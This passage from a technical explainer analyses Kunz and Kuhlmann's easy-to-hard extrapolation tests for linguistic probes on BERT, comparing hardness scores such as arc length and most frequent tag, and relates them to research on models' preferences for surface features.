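Suppose a probe scores 90% in the standard setup and 60% in the extrapolation setup. The missing 30 points could mean that the probe cannot carry over what it learned from easy examples. But they could also mean that the hard examples are difficult for any probe, including one that has trained on similar ones. The control setup separates the two:

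standard − extrapolation = (standard − control) + (control − extrapolation).

The first difference keeps the training data the same and changes the test examples, so it measures how much harder the hard set is. Only the second difference tests whether the probe extrapolates. It keeps the test examples the same and changes the training data, so it measures how much worse the probe does when it is trained only on easy examples.

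With made-up accuracies, the main patterns look like this:

| Standard (%) | Control (%) | Extrapolation (%) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 88 | 60 | The probe does not extrapolate from the easy examples. |
| 90 | 62 | 60 | The hard set is difficult even after training on the full range. |
| 90 | 75 | 60 | Half of the loss comes from the harder test set and half from the easier training set. |
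| 90 | 89 | 88 | The probe extrapolates, or the "hard" examples are not really hard. |

When extrapolation accuracy is significantly below the control's, Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that there is no evidence that the probe uses linguistic knowledge in the vectors. They don't draw this conclusion when both accuracies are low and similar. They give no threshold for "significantly", so the reader has to judge whether a gap is large enough.

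A probe with a generalisable feature should produce the pattern in the last row, but a useless hardness score would produce it too. If $m$ were a random number, the easy and hard sets would be two random samples and all three accuracies would be nearly equal. A probe's success is therefore only weak evidence that its feature generalises, unless there is an independent reason to think that the hard examples differ from the easy ones in a way that matters for the task.

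The easy set is also smaller than the full training set, which could lower extrapolation accuracy. To check this, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes on a random half of the standard training data. Accuracy fell by at most 1 point, so the amount of data cannot explain a gap of 20 points, though it might explain much of a gap of 2. The check does not test the effect of the mix of words and labels, which is the same in a random half as in the whole set but may differ in an easy half.

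### Sentence length

The simplest hardness score is the number of words in the sentence an example comes from, so every word and every arc in a sentence gets the same score. Kunz and Kuhlmann tried two pairs of cut-offs. One pair, 17 and 29 words, comes from a readability scale that Rudolf Flesch and Alan Gould published in 1949. On this scale, sentences of fewer than 17 words are no harder than "fairly easy", meaning that 88% of adults could understand them. Sentences of more than 29 words are "very difficult", and only 4.5% of adults could understand them. The other pair, 23 and 34 words, is the median and the 75th percentile in the data.

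| Cut-offs | Easy sentences | Discarded | Hard sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| readability scale | up to 16 words | 17 to 29 words | 30 words or more |
| median and 75th percentile | up to 22 words | 23 to 34 words | 35 words or more |

The median sentence length of 23 words is taken over examples, and a long sentence supplies more examples than a short one, so this median is higher than one taken over sentences would be. At most half of the words come from sentences of up to 22 words, and fewer come from sentences of up to 16. Kunz and Kuhlmann describe their smallest sets as about half the size of the full data, but the easy set from the readability scale must be smaller than that, so their check on training-set size doesn't fully cover it.

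For tagging, probes trained only on short sentences did almost as well as the control. Their extrapolation accuracy was mostly 1 or 2 points lower, and never more than 3. Kunz and Kuhlmann think the smaller training set probably accounts for much of this difference.

Accuracy fell more for dependency labelling, especially with the readability cut-offs, where extrapolation accuracy at layer 10 was 8 points below the standard setup. Long test sentences are harder in any case, so training on short sentences accounts for only part of this gap. Even so, sentence length produced smaller gaps than the study's other hardness scores, which included ones based on word statistics and on the probe's own learning.

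Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected this, because long sentences contain many simple words and relations, and short sentences can contain complicated ones. The near-equal tagging scores therefore fit the last row of the table of patterns and are little evidence of whether the probe has found a generalisable feature. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that sentence length becomes a more meaningful measure of hardness as a task depends on more context, which would explain why labelling suffered more than tagging. Sentence length also limits arc length. A sentence of 16 words cannot contain an arc longer than 15 positions, so training a probe only on such sentences excludes the longest arcs.

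Long sentences are clearly harder for parsers, which have to work out all the arcs in a sentence. McDonald and Nivre (2007), in *Characterizing the Errors of Data-Driven Dependency Parsing Models*, compared two parsers on 13 languages. One builds its analysis step by step, and they attribute its advantage on short sentences partly to there being fewer steps in which an early mistake can cause later ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann's probes treat each word or arc separately and receive the correct arc as input, so one mistake can't cause another. Parsers' difficulty with long sentences is therefore a poor guide to whether those sentences are hard for a probe.

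### Longest sentences and held-out lengths

The tagger that Søgaard and colleagues tested on the longest sentences also lost almost no performance, but their two probes on BERT's sentence vectors did clearly worse. A likely reason is that a single vector has to represent the whole sentence, so each added word leaves less room for the others. A tagging probe gets a separate vector for each word it tags.

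Their split is like Kunz and Kuhlmann's in that every test sentence is longer than every training sentence, but it doesn't leave out sentences of medium length. It also lacks a control, which would be a probe trained on sentences of all lengths and tested on the same long sentences. Without that probe's score, we can't tell how much of the drop in performance comes from the test sentences being harder.

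A further experiment at least rules out one explanation. Søgaard and colleagues picked sentence lengths at random and moved all sentences of those lengths to the test set, until it held about 10% of the data. The probe had then seen no sentence of exactly those lengths, though it had usually seen both shorter and longer ones. They also tried a test set of sentences that contain the rarest words. The error reductions for the two probing tasks, on the scale where 1 means no errors, were:

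| Test set | Word classification | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| original split | 0.520 | 0.800 |
| randomly chosen sentence lengths | 0.554 | 0.798 |
| sentences with the rarest words | 0.339 | 0.731 |
| longest sentences | 0.232 | 0.695 |

Leaving random sentence lengths out of training made almost no difference to the score on the swapped-words task and slightly raised the score on word classification. The losses on the longest sentences therefore don't come simply from lengths that were missing in training. Either the probes fail to extrapolate to greater lengths, or long sentences are harder for them whatever they were trained on.

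Søgaard and colleagues also built adversarial splits, designed to make the test set as different from the training set as possible. They picked a random sentence and used its nearest neighbours in the data as the test set. The tagger's error reduction was 0.944 on these splits, compared with 0.960 on the longest sentences. The adversarial splits therefore expose weaknesses in the tagger that splitting by sentence length hardly reveals.

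### Arc length

For dependency labelling, Kunz and Kuhlmann also tried a score that applies to each arc separately. If the head is word number $j$ in the sentence and the dependent is word number $k$, the hardness of the arc is

$$m(e) = |j - k|.$$

Adjacent words have an arc of length 1. The median length in the data is 2 and the 75th percentile is 4, so $m_1 = 2$ and $m_2 = 4$. The easy set contains only arcs of length 1, and the hard set contains arcs of length 5 or more. Because length 1 alone is a very narrow range for training, Kunz and Kuhlmann added a softened split with $m_1 = 3$, whose easy set also includes arcs of length 2.

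The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" shows how the split works. The English Web Treebank follows Universal Dependencies, which annotates many languages with a common set of labels. In this scheme, the adjective "rusty" is the head of the sentence, and both the subject and "are" depend on it. The Universal Dependencies *Treebank Statistics* web pages, which give counts for each label, include the clause "the results are the same", annotated in this way.

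| Dependent (position) | Head (position) | Label | Length | Original split | Softened split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (1) | keys (2) | determiner | 1 | easy | easy |
| keys (2) | rusty (7) | nominal subject | 5 | hard | hard |
| to (3) | cabinet (5) | case marker | 2 | discarded | easy |
| the (4) | cabinet (5) | determiner | 1 | easy | easy |
| cabinet (5) | keys (2) | nominal modifier | 3 | discarded | discarded |
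| are (6) | rusty (7) | copula | 1 | easy | easy |

"Rusty" has no head among the sentence's words. The treebank attaches it to an artificial root, but BERT has no vector for that root, so this arc presumably doesn't appear in the experiment.

A single sentence can thus contain both easy and hard arcs, which is impossible when sentence length is the score. The experiment takes its easy training arcs and hard test arcs from different sentences. To label the hard arc correctly, the probe has to identify "keys" as the subject of "rusty" even though four words separate them and one of those words, "cabinet", is a noun closer to the adjective. In the training data, every subject was right next to its head, as in "she left".

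The results were very different from those for sentence length. After training on arcs of length 1, the probe labelled at most 46% of the hard arcs correctly, whichever layer it used. With the softened split, it labelled at most 62% correctly. In the control setup, where the probe trained on arcs of all lengths, its best accuracy on the hard arcs was 85%, which is 39 points above the first score and 23 above the second. A smaller training set alone cannot explain gaps this large, since halving the data at random lowered accuracy by at most 1 point.

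Long arcs are also somewhat harder in themselves, since the control setup scored clearly below the standard one. McDonald and Nivre found that even a parser with no built-in preference for short arcs did slightly worse on long ones. They attributed this to long arcs being more common in ambiguous constructions.

Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that, with arc length as the score, there is no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge from BERT's vectors. They contrast this with earlier studies that used ordinary test sets and reached more favourable conclusions. Their conclusion is a little stronger than their results support, because they also note that extrapolation accuracy stayed above random guessing for all their scores, so the probe must get some useful information from the vectors. They regard arc length as one of their two most informative scores because it is easy to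 understand and control and clearly separates the setups. It would also work for other tasks on pairs of words, such as deciding whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun.

Research on parsers supports the idea that a mismatch in arc length between training and test data can lower accuracy. In *The Impact of Edge Displacement Vaserstein Distance on UD Parsing Performance*, Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2022) compared treebanks in many languages, using 94 trained models of one parser and 90 of another. They used the signed distance from head to dependent, which records direction as well as length. For each treebank, they measured how much the distribution of these distances in the training data would have to shift to match the test data. Parsers were less accurate on treebanks with larger mismatches, even after controlling for other factors such as the amount of training data. However,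 Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez were less confident in this connection after they grouped sentences by length. They also studied ordinary treebanks, where training and test data both contain arcs of many lengths, whereas the two ranges in Kunz and Kuhlmann's split do not overlap.

### Labels that are rare among short arcs

A difference in labels could also explain the drop. Short and long arcs tend to have different labels, so a probe trained only on short arcs has few or no training examples for some of the labels in the test. It would then fail on those labels even if BERT represented them the same way at every distance. Kunz and Kuhlmann raise the problem of patterns missing from the easy set for another of their hardness scores, but not for arc length. What follows is therefore an inference from their cut-offs and from treebank counts, not a published result.

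McDonald and Nivre observed that long arcs typically link a word to the main verb or the root of the sentence. Short arcs often link determiners and adjectives to nouns. Universal Dependencies' statistics for the English Web Treebank show the same tendency. These statistics may come from a later release than the one Kunz and Kuhlmann used, and they include only the average arc length for each label, not the number of arcs at each length.

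| Label | Example (dependent in italics) | Number of arcs | Average length | Dependent comes before head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| determiner | *the* keys | 19,441 | 1.64 | 100% |
| adverbial modifier | *really* good | 13,980 | 2.08 | 76% |
| nominal subject | *she* left | 19,889 | 2.53 | 96% |
| coordinating conjunction | cats *and* dogs | 8,292 | 2.57 | 100% |
| nominal modifier | keys to the *cabinet* | 8,438 | 3.47 | 1% |
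| conjunct | cats and *dogs* | 9,349 | 6.88 | 0% |
| adverbial clause | left because it *rained* | 4,540 | 6.98 | 25% |
| punctuation | it rained *.* | 29,683 | 7.39 | 33% |
| parataxis (loosely attached clause) | it works, I *think* | 2,046 | 11.07 | 4% |

The problem could be serious for the conjunct label. In "cats and dogs", the word "dogs" depends on "cats", and the conjunction stands between them, so the arc has length 2. In a list, a comma usually stands between the two words. Conjuncts are therefore almost never adjacent to their heads, so a training set of length-1 arcs must contain hardly any, even though Universal Dependencies lists more than 9,000 in the treebank. Nominal modifiers, of which it lists more than 8,000, usually have the same problem because a preposition comes between the two nouns.

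If a label never occurs in training, the probe learns to give it a probability close to zero. Its effect on the test score is easy to calculate. Let $q_y$ be the share of hard arcs with label $y$, and $a_y$ the probe's accuracy on those arcs. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_y q_y a_y \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{y \in U} q_y,$$

where $U$ is the set of labels that the probe never predicts. If such labels made up 20% of the hard arcs, for example, no probe could score above 80%, however good the features in the vectors. The control setup has no such limit, because its training data include long arcs.

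Labels that are merely rare in training can also cause errors. A probe learns from its training data how common each label is, and it combines this with the evidence in the vectors. Suppose label A makes up 1% of short arcs and 10% of long ones, while label B makes up 10% of short arcs and 5% of long ones. Now take a long arc whose vectors are five times as likely under A as under B. Given the true proportions among long arcs, the odds in favour of A are

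$$5 \times \frac{10}{5} = 10 \text{ to } 1.$$

A probe that has learned the proportions among short arcs gets

$$5 \times \frac{1}{10} = 0.5 \text{ to } 1,$$

and answers B. Yet it has read the evidence in the vectors correctly. Its mistake comes entirely from the label frequencies in its training data.

The easy and hard examples also differ in arc direction. In the table, every label with an average length below 3 usually has the dependent first, and every label above 3 usually has the head first. The hardness score $|j-k|$ ignores direction, so a probe may be tested on unfamiliar directions as well as unfamiliar distances.

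The softened split fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with a probe that simply extrapolates badly. Raising $m_1$ from 2 to 3 adds conjuncts and nominal modifiers to the training data, because phrases such as "cats and dogs" and "cup of tea" contain them at length 2. Extrapolation accuracy rose by 16 points with this change, but a probe that extrapolates badly would also improve when the training range moves closer to the test range.

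Punctuation probably has the opposite effect and inflates the overall score. It accounts for 12% of all arcs in Universal Dependencies, and its arcs are long on average, so it may well make up a large part of the hard set. Kunz and Kuhlmann do not mention excluding it. A probe can label a full stop correctly at any distance just by recognising it. If punctuation made up a quarter of the hard arcs and the probe got all of it right, an overall accuracy of 46% would mean only 28% on the remaining arcs.

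The average lengths don't show how much of the 39-point gap comes from missing and rare labels. Separate accuracies for each label would help, but Kunz and Kuhlmann report only one for all labels. Nominal subjects would be especially informative because they are common and occur both next to their heads and far from them. If the probe labelled adjacent subjects well and distant ones badly, missing labels could not be the reason, although differences in label frequency might still contribute.

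A second control could also account for label frequencies by training the probe on arcs of all lengths, sampled so that each label is as common as it is among the short arcs, and testing it on the same hard arcs. A score near 46% would mean that the mix of labels explains most of the drop, while a score near 85% would mean that the probe depends on the words being close together.

### Arc length under another annotation scheme

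Arc lengths also depend on how linguists draw the arcs. Chen and Gerdes, in *The relation between dependency distance and frequency*, consider some distances in Universal Dependencies artificially long. They used a variant, Surface-syntactic Universal Dependencies, in which function words such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs can be heads. In this variant, "are" is the head of "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", so the arc from the subject "keys" has length 4 instead of 5. Under Kunz and Kuhlmann's cut-offs, this moves the arc from the hard set to the discarded middle.

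The annotation scheme can affect the whole split. Chen and Gerdes counted arc lengths in an English treebank of 1,000 sentences from news and Wikipedia. Of about 20,200 arcs, 10,236 had length 1 and 4,157 had length 2. Since more than half of the arcs have length 1, the median is 1. Kunz and Kuhlmann's rule would then put only arcs shorter than 1 in the easy set, which would leave it empty. The comparison is not exact, because the texts differ as well as the scheme. But it shows that percentile cut-offs can fail when a score takes only a few common values, and that results based on arc length may not carry over from one annotation scheme to another.

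### Newer models

A brief search found no repetition of Kunz and Kuhlmann's protocol on newer models. The closest experiment is in *Dive into the Chasm* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2024), which tested linear probes on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych split their data by topic, so that the probe trained on arguments about some subjects, such as nuclear energy, and was tested on arguments about others, such as gun control. They did not choose the test arguments to be harder than the training ones.

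They measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. For the syntactic tasks, the change of topic made little difference:

| Model | Dependency task, same topics | Dependency task, new topics | Tagging, same topics | Tagging, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25.4 | 25.6 | 68.5 | 67.5 |
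| Pythia (12 billion parameters) | 38.3 | 35.4 | 79.5 | 77.7 |
| LLaMA-2 (13 billion parameters) | 44.4 | 41.8 | 81.0 | 80.6 |

By contrast, on the task of classifying arguments as for, against or neutral, LLaMA-2's score fell from 66.8 to 44.2. The syntactic results suggest that a grammar probe can cope with some changes between training and test data, and that not every change causes a drop as large as the one for arc length. But arguments about gun control and nuclear energy both contain short and long arcs, so these probes could train on both lengths. No one has tested whether a probe on a larger model could learn to label long arcs from short ones alone.

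## Hardness from word statistics and from the probe's own learning

Sentence length and arc length don't depend on which words a sentence contains, so they don't address an obvious shortcut in tagging, the identity of the word. Most words have the same tag nearly every time they occur, so a probe can learn each one's tag and ignore the rest of the sentence. Even on ELMo's layer 0, Voita and Titov's probe tagged most words correctly. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore tried two hardness scores based on how often each word has each tag, and two more based on how a probe learns each example.

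### The most frequent tag

The most-frequent-tag score looks up which tag a word has most often in the training sentences. For a word $w$ with the correct tag $y$,

$$m(e) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is the most frequent tag of } w \text{ in the training sentences,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Examples that score 0 are easy and examples that score 1 are hard. Since there are only two scores, this split doesn't need percentile cutoffs or discard a middle group of examples.

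Suppose "run" occurs eight times as a verb and twice as a noun in the training sentences. Then "run" is easy in "they run a shop" and hard in "the run tired her". The easy training set contains "run" only as a verb, and every other word in it also has just one tag, so a table that lists each word's usual tag fits the easy set perfectly. On the hard set, the same table is wrong about every word it lists, because a listed word gets into the hard set only when its tag is not the usual one. If the hard examples were long sentences instead, this shortcut might only stop helping.

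The easy set thus resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word also has one fixed tag, except that the easy set's tags are real rather than random. A probe can fit the easy set by memorising each word's tag, such as that "run" is a verb, or by learning what the vectors of verbs have in common. The easy set does not favour either solution.

### What the layers showed

The hard set was difficult even for probes trained on the full data. Across BERT's layers, accuracy was 11 to 35 points lower in the control setup than in the standard setup, and 23 to 42 points lower in the extrapolation setup. Accuracy on the hard set was very low in the first layers and much higher in the upper ones.

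Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that probes on the first layers rely heavily on information about the particular word, while probes on later layers use more generalisable information and so extrapolate better. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because at layer 0 the vector for "run" is the same in both example sentences, apart from its position, so a probe has no good way to tag the two occurrences differently.

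The claim about better extrapolation is less certain, because the two ranges limit how far apart the control and extrapolation setups can be. In the layer where the control lost 35 points, extrapolation lost at most 42, a gap of at most 7 points. In the layer where the control lost only 11 points, extrapolation lost at least 23, a gap of at least 12 points. The extra loss from training only on easy examples, measured in points, was therefore not largest where the hard words were hardest. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that the gap is widest in the early layers only in relative terms, and that the pattern is less clear in absolute numbers.

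A probe can also score well on a later layer without using abstract grammar. It could tag "run" as a noun because "the" comes before it, and this cue works as well on hard examples as on easy ones. The split therefore tests whether a probe relies on a word's identity, but it can't rule out that the probe relies only on context.

The hard set probably also contains many words that never occur in the training sentences. Kunz and Kuhlmann do not discuss such words for this score, but their formula gives a score of 1 to any word with no most frequent tag. The layer 0 results also suggest that there were many. If the hard set contained only known words with unusual tags, a control probe at layer 0 would give most of them their usual tag and get nearly all of them wrong. Yet the control never fell more than 35 points below the standard setup. If standard accuracy at layer 0 was 85%, for example,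 the control was right on at least half of the hard set, and most of those correct answers must have been for new words. A probe can often tag a new word even without context, because the word appeared in BERT's own training data and BERT gives it a vector similar to those of other nouns or verbs. The low scores may therefore reflect both new words and unusual tags, and the shortcut of choosing a word's usual tag conflicts with the correct tag only for known words. Separate accuracies for known and new words would show how much each contributes.

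### Tag proportions

The tag-proportions score is a graded version of the same idea. If $f(w, y)$ is the share of the word's occurrences in the training sentences that have the tag $y$, then

$$m(e) = 1 - f(w, y).$$

Words missing from the training sentences get a score of 1. With invented proportions, the two scores compare as follows:

| Example | Share of the word's occurrences with this tag | Most frequent tag | Tag proportions |
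|---|---|---|---|
| "the" as a determiner | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| "run" as a verb | 80% | 0 | 0.20 |
| "that" as a conjunction | 55% | 0 | 0.45 |
| "run" as a noun | 20% | 1 | 0.80 |
| a word missing from the training sentences | none | 1 | 1 |

With the cut-offs at the median and the 75th percentile, "that" can count as hard when it is a conjunction, even though conjunction is its usual tag. About half of the hard examples had their word's usual tag, so a lookup table of usual tags would get about half of them right.

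The results were correspondingly weaker. Control accuracy was slightly higher than with the most frequent tag, especially in the lower layers, and the gap between control and extrapolation shrank more clearly. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the extrapolation probes did so badly before that the extra easy examples made a large difference to their scores. They consider the most frequent tag better motivated and more informative. Like arc length, the graded score can leave the easy set empty, in this case if more than half of the words always have the same tag.

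### Preferences for surface or linguistic features

The easy set in the most-frequent-tag split is ambiguous because two different features predict its labels. Two other research groups built ambiguous training data to find out which feature a language model would use. Both groups fine-tuned the models' own weights, so their results apply to probes on frozen models only by analogy. But the results do show that a classifier can fail such a test even when the right feature is available to it.

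Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, created a dataset called MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set. It pairs four linguistic features with five surface features, which gives 20 tasks. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form. "Cats who eat mice are purring" has it, and "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not. One surface feature is whether the sentence contains the word "the". Paired, they produce this design:

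| Sentences | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| training | yes | yes | 1 |
| training | no | no | 0 |
| test | yes | no | 1 |
| test | no | yes | 0 |

The test sentences also come from different templates, so that a model cannot succeed just by recognising a familiar sentence pattern.

Warstadt and colleagues scored each model by the Matthews correlation between its answers and the test set labels. A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature gets every answer wrong and scores −1. When both labels are equally common and a model has the same accuracy $a$ on each, the score is $2a - 1$.

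They trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public base version, which they estimate had trained on about 30 billion words. They first fine-tuned every model on unambiguous tasks, each with a single feature, to check that the model could use that feature. Most models scored close to the maximum. The main exceptions were models trained on less than 100 million words, which did poorly on two of the linguistic features. They excluded a model's results for any feature on which it had failed this check.

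On the ambiguous tasks, only the public RoBERTa followed the linguistic feature with any consistency, and even this model often followed the surface feature. The others clearly favoured the surface features overall. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with sentences in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the linguistic one. The more text a model had trained on, the fewer such sentences it needed:

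| Text in the model's original training | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | not fully achieved even at 1% |
| 10 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words | partly achieved at 0% |

The models thus learned to represent many linguistic features long before they relied on them over surface features. The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models did not rely on sentence length, even without corrective examples, but they relied heavily on capitalisation (whether every word began with a capital letter). The public RoBERTa usually relied on the linguistic feature rather than the presence of "the", even though the presence of "the" predicted the training labels perfectly.

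### How easily a model can extract each feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which feature a model would use. They started from a known failure in which BERT, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another, accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because both sentences contain the same words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy.

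They hypothesized that two things determine the outcome. The first is how easily the model can extract the correct feature compared with the shortcut. They measured this by dividing the shortcut's description length by the correct feature's, where description length is Voita and Titov's count of the bits needed to transmit the labels. A higher ratio means that the correct feature is relatively easier to extract. The second is the share of training examples in which the shortcut occurs without the correct feature, since these examples are evidence against the shortcut.

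They tested this first on sequences of ten numbers with a small recurrent network. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. It took about 0.4 kilobits to encode, while the correct features varied widely:

| Correct feature | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| the sequence contains the number 1 | 0.29 |
| the first two numbers are equal | 175.74 |
| two adjacent numbers are equal | 242.20 |
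| the first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 |

When the network only had to detect the number 1, it made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When it had to compare the first and last numbers, it kept following the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 sets of English sentences, each pairing a grammatical rule with a shortcut. In one set, the model had to judge whether a verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" and "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" both contain the shortcut, but only the first is grammatical. They started from 2,000 training examples and varied the share of sentences like the second from 0% to 50%. They recorded the lowest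 share at which the model solved the task almost perfectly, with an F-score above 0.99.

This share tended to be smaller when the correct feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model from Google. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. When the correct feature was the easier one, models often used it even without evidence against the shortcut. Both models could detect all 20 correct features when tested on them alone, so missing information did not cause their failures. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown a causal link, because they did not test the effect of changing how easy a feature was to extract.

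If probes behave similarly, a low extrapolation score on the most-frequent-tag split may mean only that a word's identity is easier to read from the vectors than its role in the sentence. The easy set contains no evidence against the shortcut of giving each word its most frequent tag, whereas the control setup's training data include every noun "run" that the easy set leaves out. A researcher could follow Warstadt and colleagues' method and add hard examples to the easy set a few at a time. If accuracy recovered after a handful, the vectors would already contain a usable contextual feature that the probe had not used. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested only the easy set and the control setup, not the mixtures in between.

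### Later work on feature preferences

Other researchers have reused MSGS, mostly for small models. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, used a reduced version with six ambiguous tasks, described in *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023). According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), scores were largely negative, so most models still favoured surface features. One exception was ELC-BERT, a modified BERT that sometimes scored much higher than Llama 2, a far larger model from Meta. Another was Contextualizer, which the same paper cites as a success for curriculum learning, the practice of presenting training data in a planned order. The official results in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) give ELC-BERT an MSGS score of 47.2 on the 100-million-word track and 29.4 on the 10-million-word track, compared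 with 27.7 and −9.7 for another model, BootBERT. More text helped both models, but their design also mattered.

The same kind of ambiguity can arise in a prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) studied this in GPT-3, which tended to treat the labels as marking sentiment rather than topic, according to a summary in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). The second paper found that reinforcement learning also leads models towards features that are easier to extract.

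*Think Twice* (2023) found that question-answering models with more parameters and training data relied less on shortcuts, with some exceptions. It also found that models trained directly on datasets normally reserved for out-of-distribution tests still relied on shortcuts more than people do. A model can therefore improve on a new dataset by learning shortcuts that happen to work there. This is another reason to test on a change that the researcher can describe.

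### Speed of learning

Kunz and Kuhlmann's other two scores come from curriculum learning, where a model's own performance often determines which examples count as difficult. For both scores, they trained an ensemble of 10 probes on the full training data. These probes had the same architecture and training procedure as the probe under test and differed only in their random seeds.

The speed-of-learning score treats an example as hard if the probes take a long time to get it right. Kunz and Kuhlmann stopped each probe at seven checkpoints early in training, apparently after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 batches, and had it label every example. If $c$ is the number of correct answers for an example, out of a possible $7 \times 10 = 70$, then

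$$m(e) = \frac{1}{c + 1}.$$

An example that every probe labels correctly at every checkpoint scores 1/71, or about 0.014. One that all ten probes label correctly only at the last four checkpoints scores 1/41, or about 0.024. An example that no probe ever labels correctly scores 1. Because the cut-offs are percentiles, only the order of the scores matters, so ranking the examples by $c$ would give the same split.

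This score produced the largest gap between control and extrapolation in the study. The control did about as well as the standard setup, and in dependency labelling it did slightly better in every layer except layer 0. So the examples scored as hard were not very hard for a probe trained on similar ones. But accuracy fell sharply when the probe trained only on the easy set. In that case, it also kept falling towards the higher layers, although probes for syntax usually do best in the middle layers.

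Kunz and Kuhlmann are cautious about treating such a large gap as strong evidence that the probe cannot extrapolate, because the easy set may leave out whole patterns that the probes learn later. These patterns may be rare rather than difficult, with too few examples for a probe to learn them in its first few batches. A probe can't be expected to apply a pattern it never trained on.

Examples with rare labels probably end up in the hard set, although Kunz and Kuhlmann did not check this. After two batches, a probe has probably learned little more than which labels are common, so it would get examples with those labels right from the start and miss those with rare labels. Test labels that hardly occur in the training data could then cause the collapse, as they cause part of the drop for long arcs.

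The score also favours shortcuts. Lovering and colleagues point out that a classifier learns an easily extracted feature quickly, which is why the feature's description length is short. The examples that probes learn first are therefore probably those that the most easily extracted feature gets right, whether or not that feature generalises. A probe trained only on such examples can fit them without learning anything else. Kunz and Kuhlmann make a similar point and consider the score hard to interpret, because it takes a separate analysis of the examples to find out what distinguishes the easy set from the hard one.

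### Example loss

The loss score uses the same 10 probes after they have finished training. A probe's loss on an example is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gives to the correct label, and the score is the average over the ensemble:

$$m(e) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \log \frac{1}{p_i(y \mid x)}.$$

A confident correct answer gives a loss near zero, and a confident wrong answer gives a high one.

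The control setup scored lower with this split than with any other. In tagging, extrapolation accuracy was very close to the control in most layers, so by Kunz and Kuhlmann's rule those layers show no evidence of a failure to extrapolate. The exceptions were layers 6 to 8, where extrapolation accuracy fell sharply even though the other two setups did best there. In dependency labelling, all three setups were further apart than in tagging, and the gap between control and extrapolation was especially wide.

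Kunz and Kuhlmann call the score circular because it fills the hard set with the examples that probes of this kind get wrong. A simple calculation shows how much this alone can lower the score. Suppose the hard set is the quarter of the test examples with the highest loss, and the standard probe gets a share $\varepsilon$ of all test examples wrong. Wrong answers usually have the highest losses, so as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most one quarter, nearly all of them fall into the hard set. The control's accuracy there is then roughly

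$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.25} = 1 - 4\varepsilon.$$

A standard accuracy of 95% falls to about 80% on the hard set, 90% to 60%, and 75% to zero. The way the split selects its examples causes these drops, so they would occur whatever the vectors contained.

The circularity mainly affects the comparison between standard and control. It does not explain the collapse in layers 6 to 8, since the control uses the same hard set, and Kunz and Kuhlmann offer no explanation for it. Averaging over 10 probes was meant to make the score less dependent on one model, but all 10 share the same architecture and training data. Kunz and Kuhlmann regard this score as even less transparent than speed of learning, because it is difficult to say what the examples with a high loss have in common.

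### Comparing the hardness scores

Kunz and Kuhlmann judge the scores by how transparent they are, how well a researcher can control them, and how well they separate easy examples from hard ones. They favour arc length and the most frequent tag. The most frequent tag also suits other tasks that give single words a label from a limited set, such as finding names or identifying word senses. In her dissertation, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Kunz (2024) later described these stricter setups as "artificial distribution shifts". This term fits all six scores, including those for which nobody can say exactly what has shifted.

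| Hardness score | Transparency | Control over the split | Standard compared with control | Control compared with extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence length (both tasks) | high | cut-offs in words | small difference in tagging, larger in labelling | at most 3 points apart in tagging, more in labelling |
| arc length (labelling) | high | cut-offs in word positions | control clearly lower | best layers 39 points apart, or 23 with the softened split |
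| most frequent tag (tagging) | high | fixed by the word counts, with no adjustable gap | control 11 to 35 points lower | extrapolation clearly lower |
| tag proportions (tagging) | fairly high, but the hard set mixes usual and unusual tags | adjustable cut-offs | slightly smaller difference than for the most frequent tag | clearly smaller difference than for the most frequent tag |
| speed of learning (both tasks) | low | adjustable cut-offs, but the probes determine the ranking | almost no difference | largest difference of all |
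| example loss (both tasks) | lowest | adjustable cut-offs, but the probes determine the ranking | largest difference, mostly by construction | small in tagging except in layers 6 to 8, large in labelling |

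## From simple statements to negated, compound and longer texts

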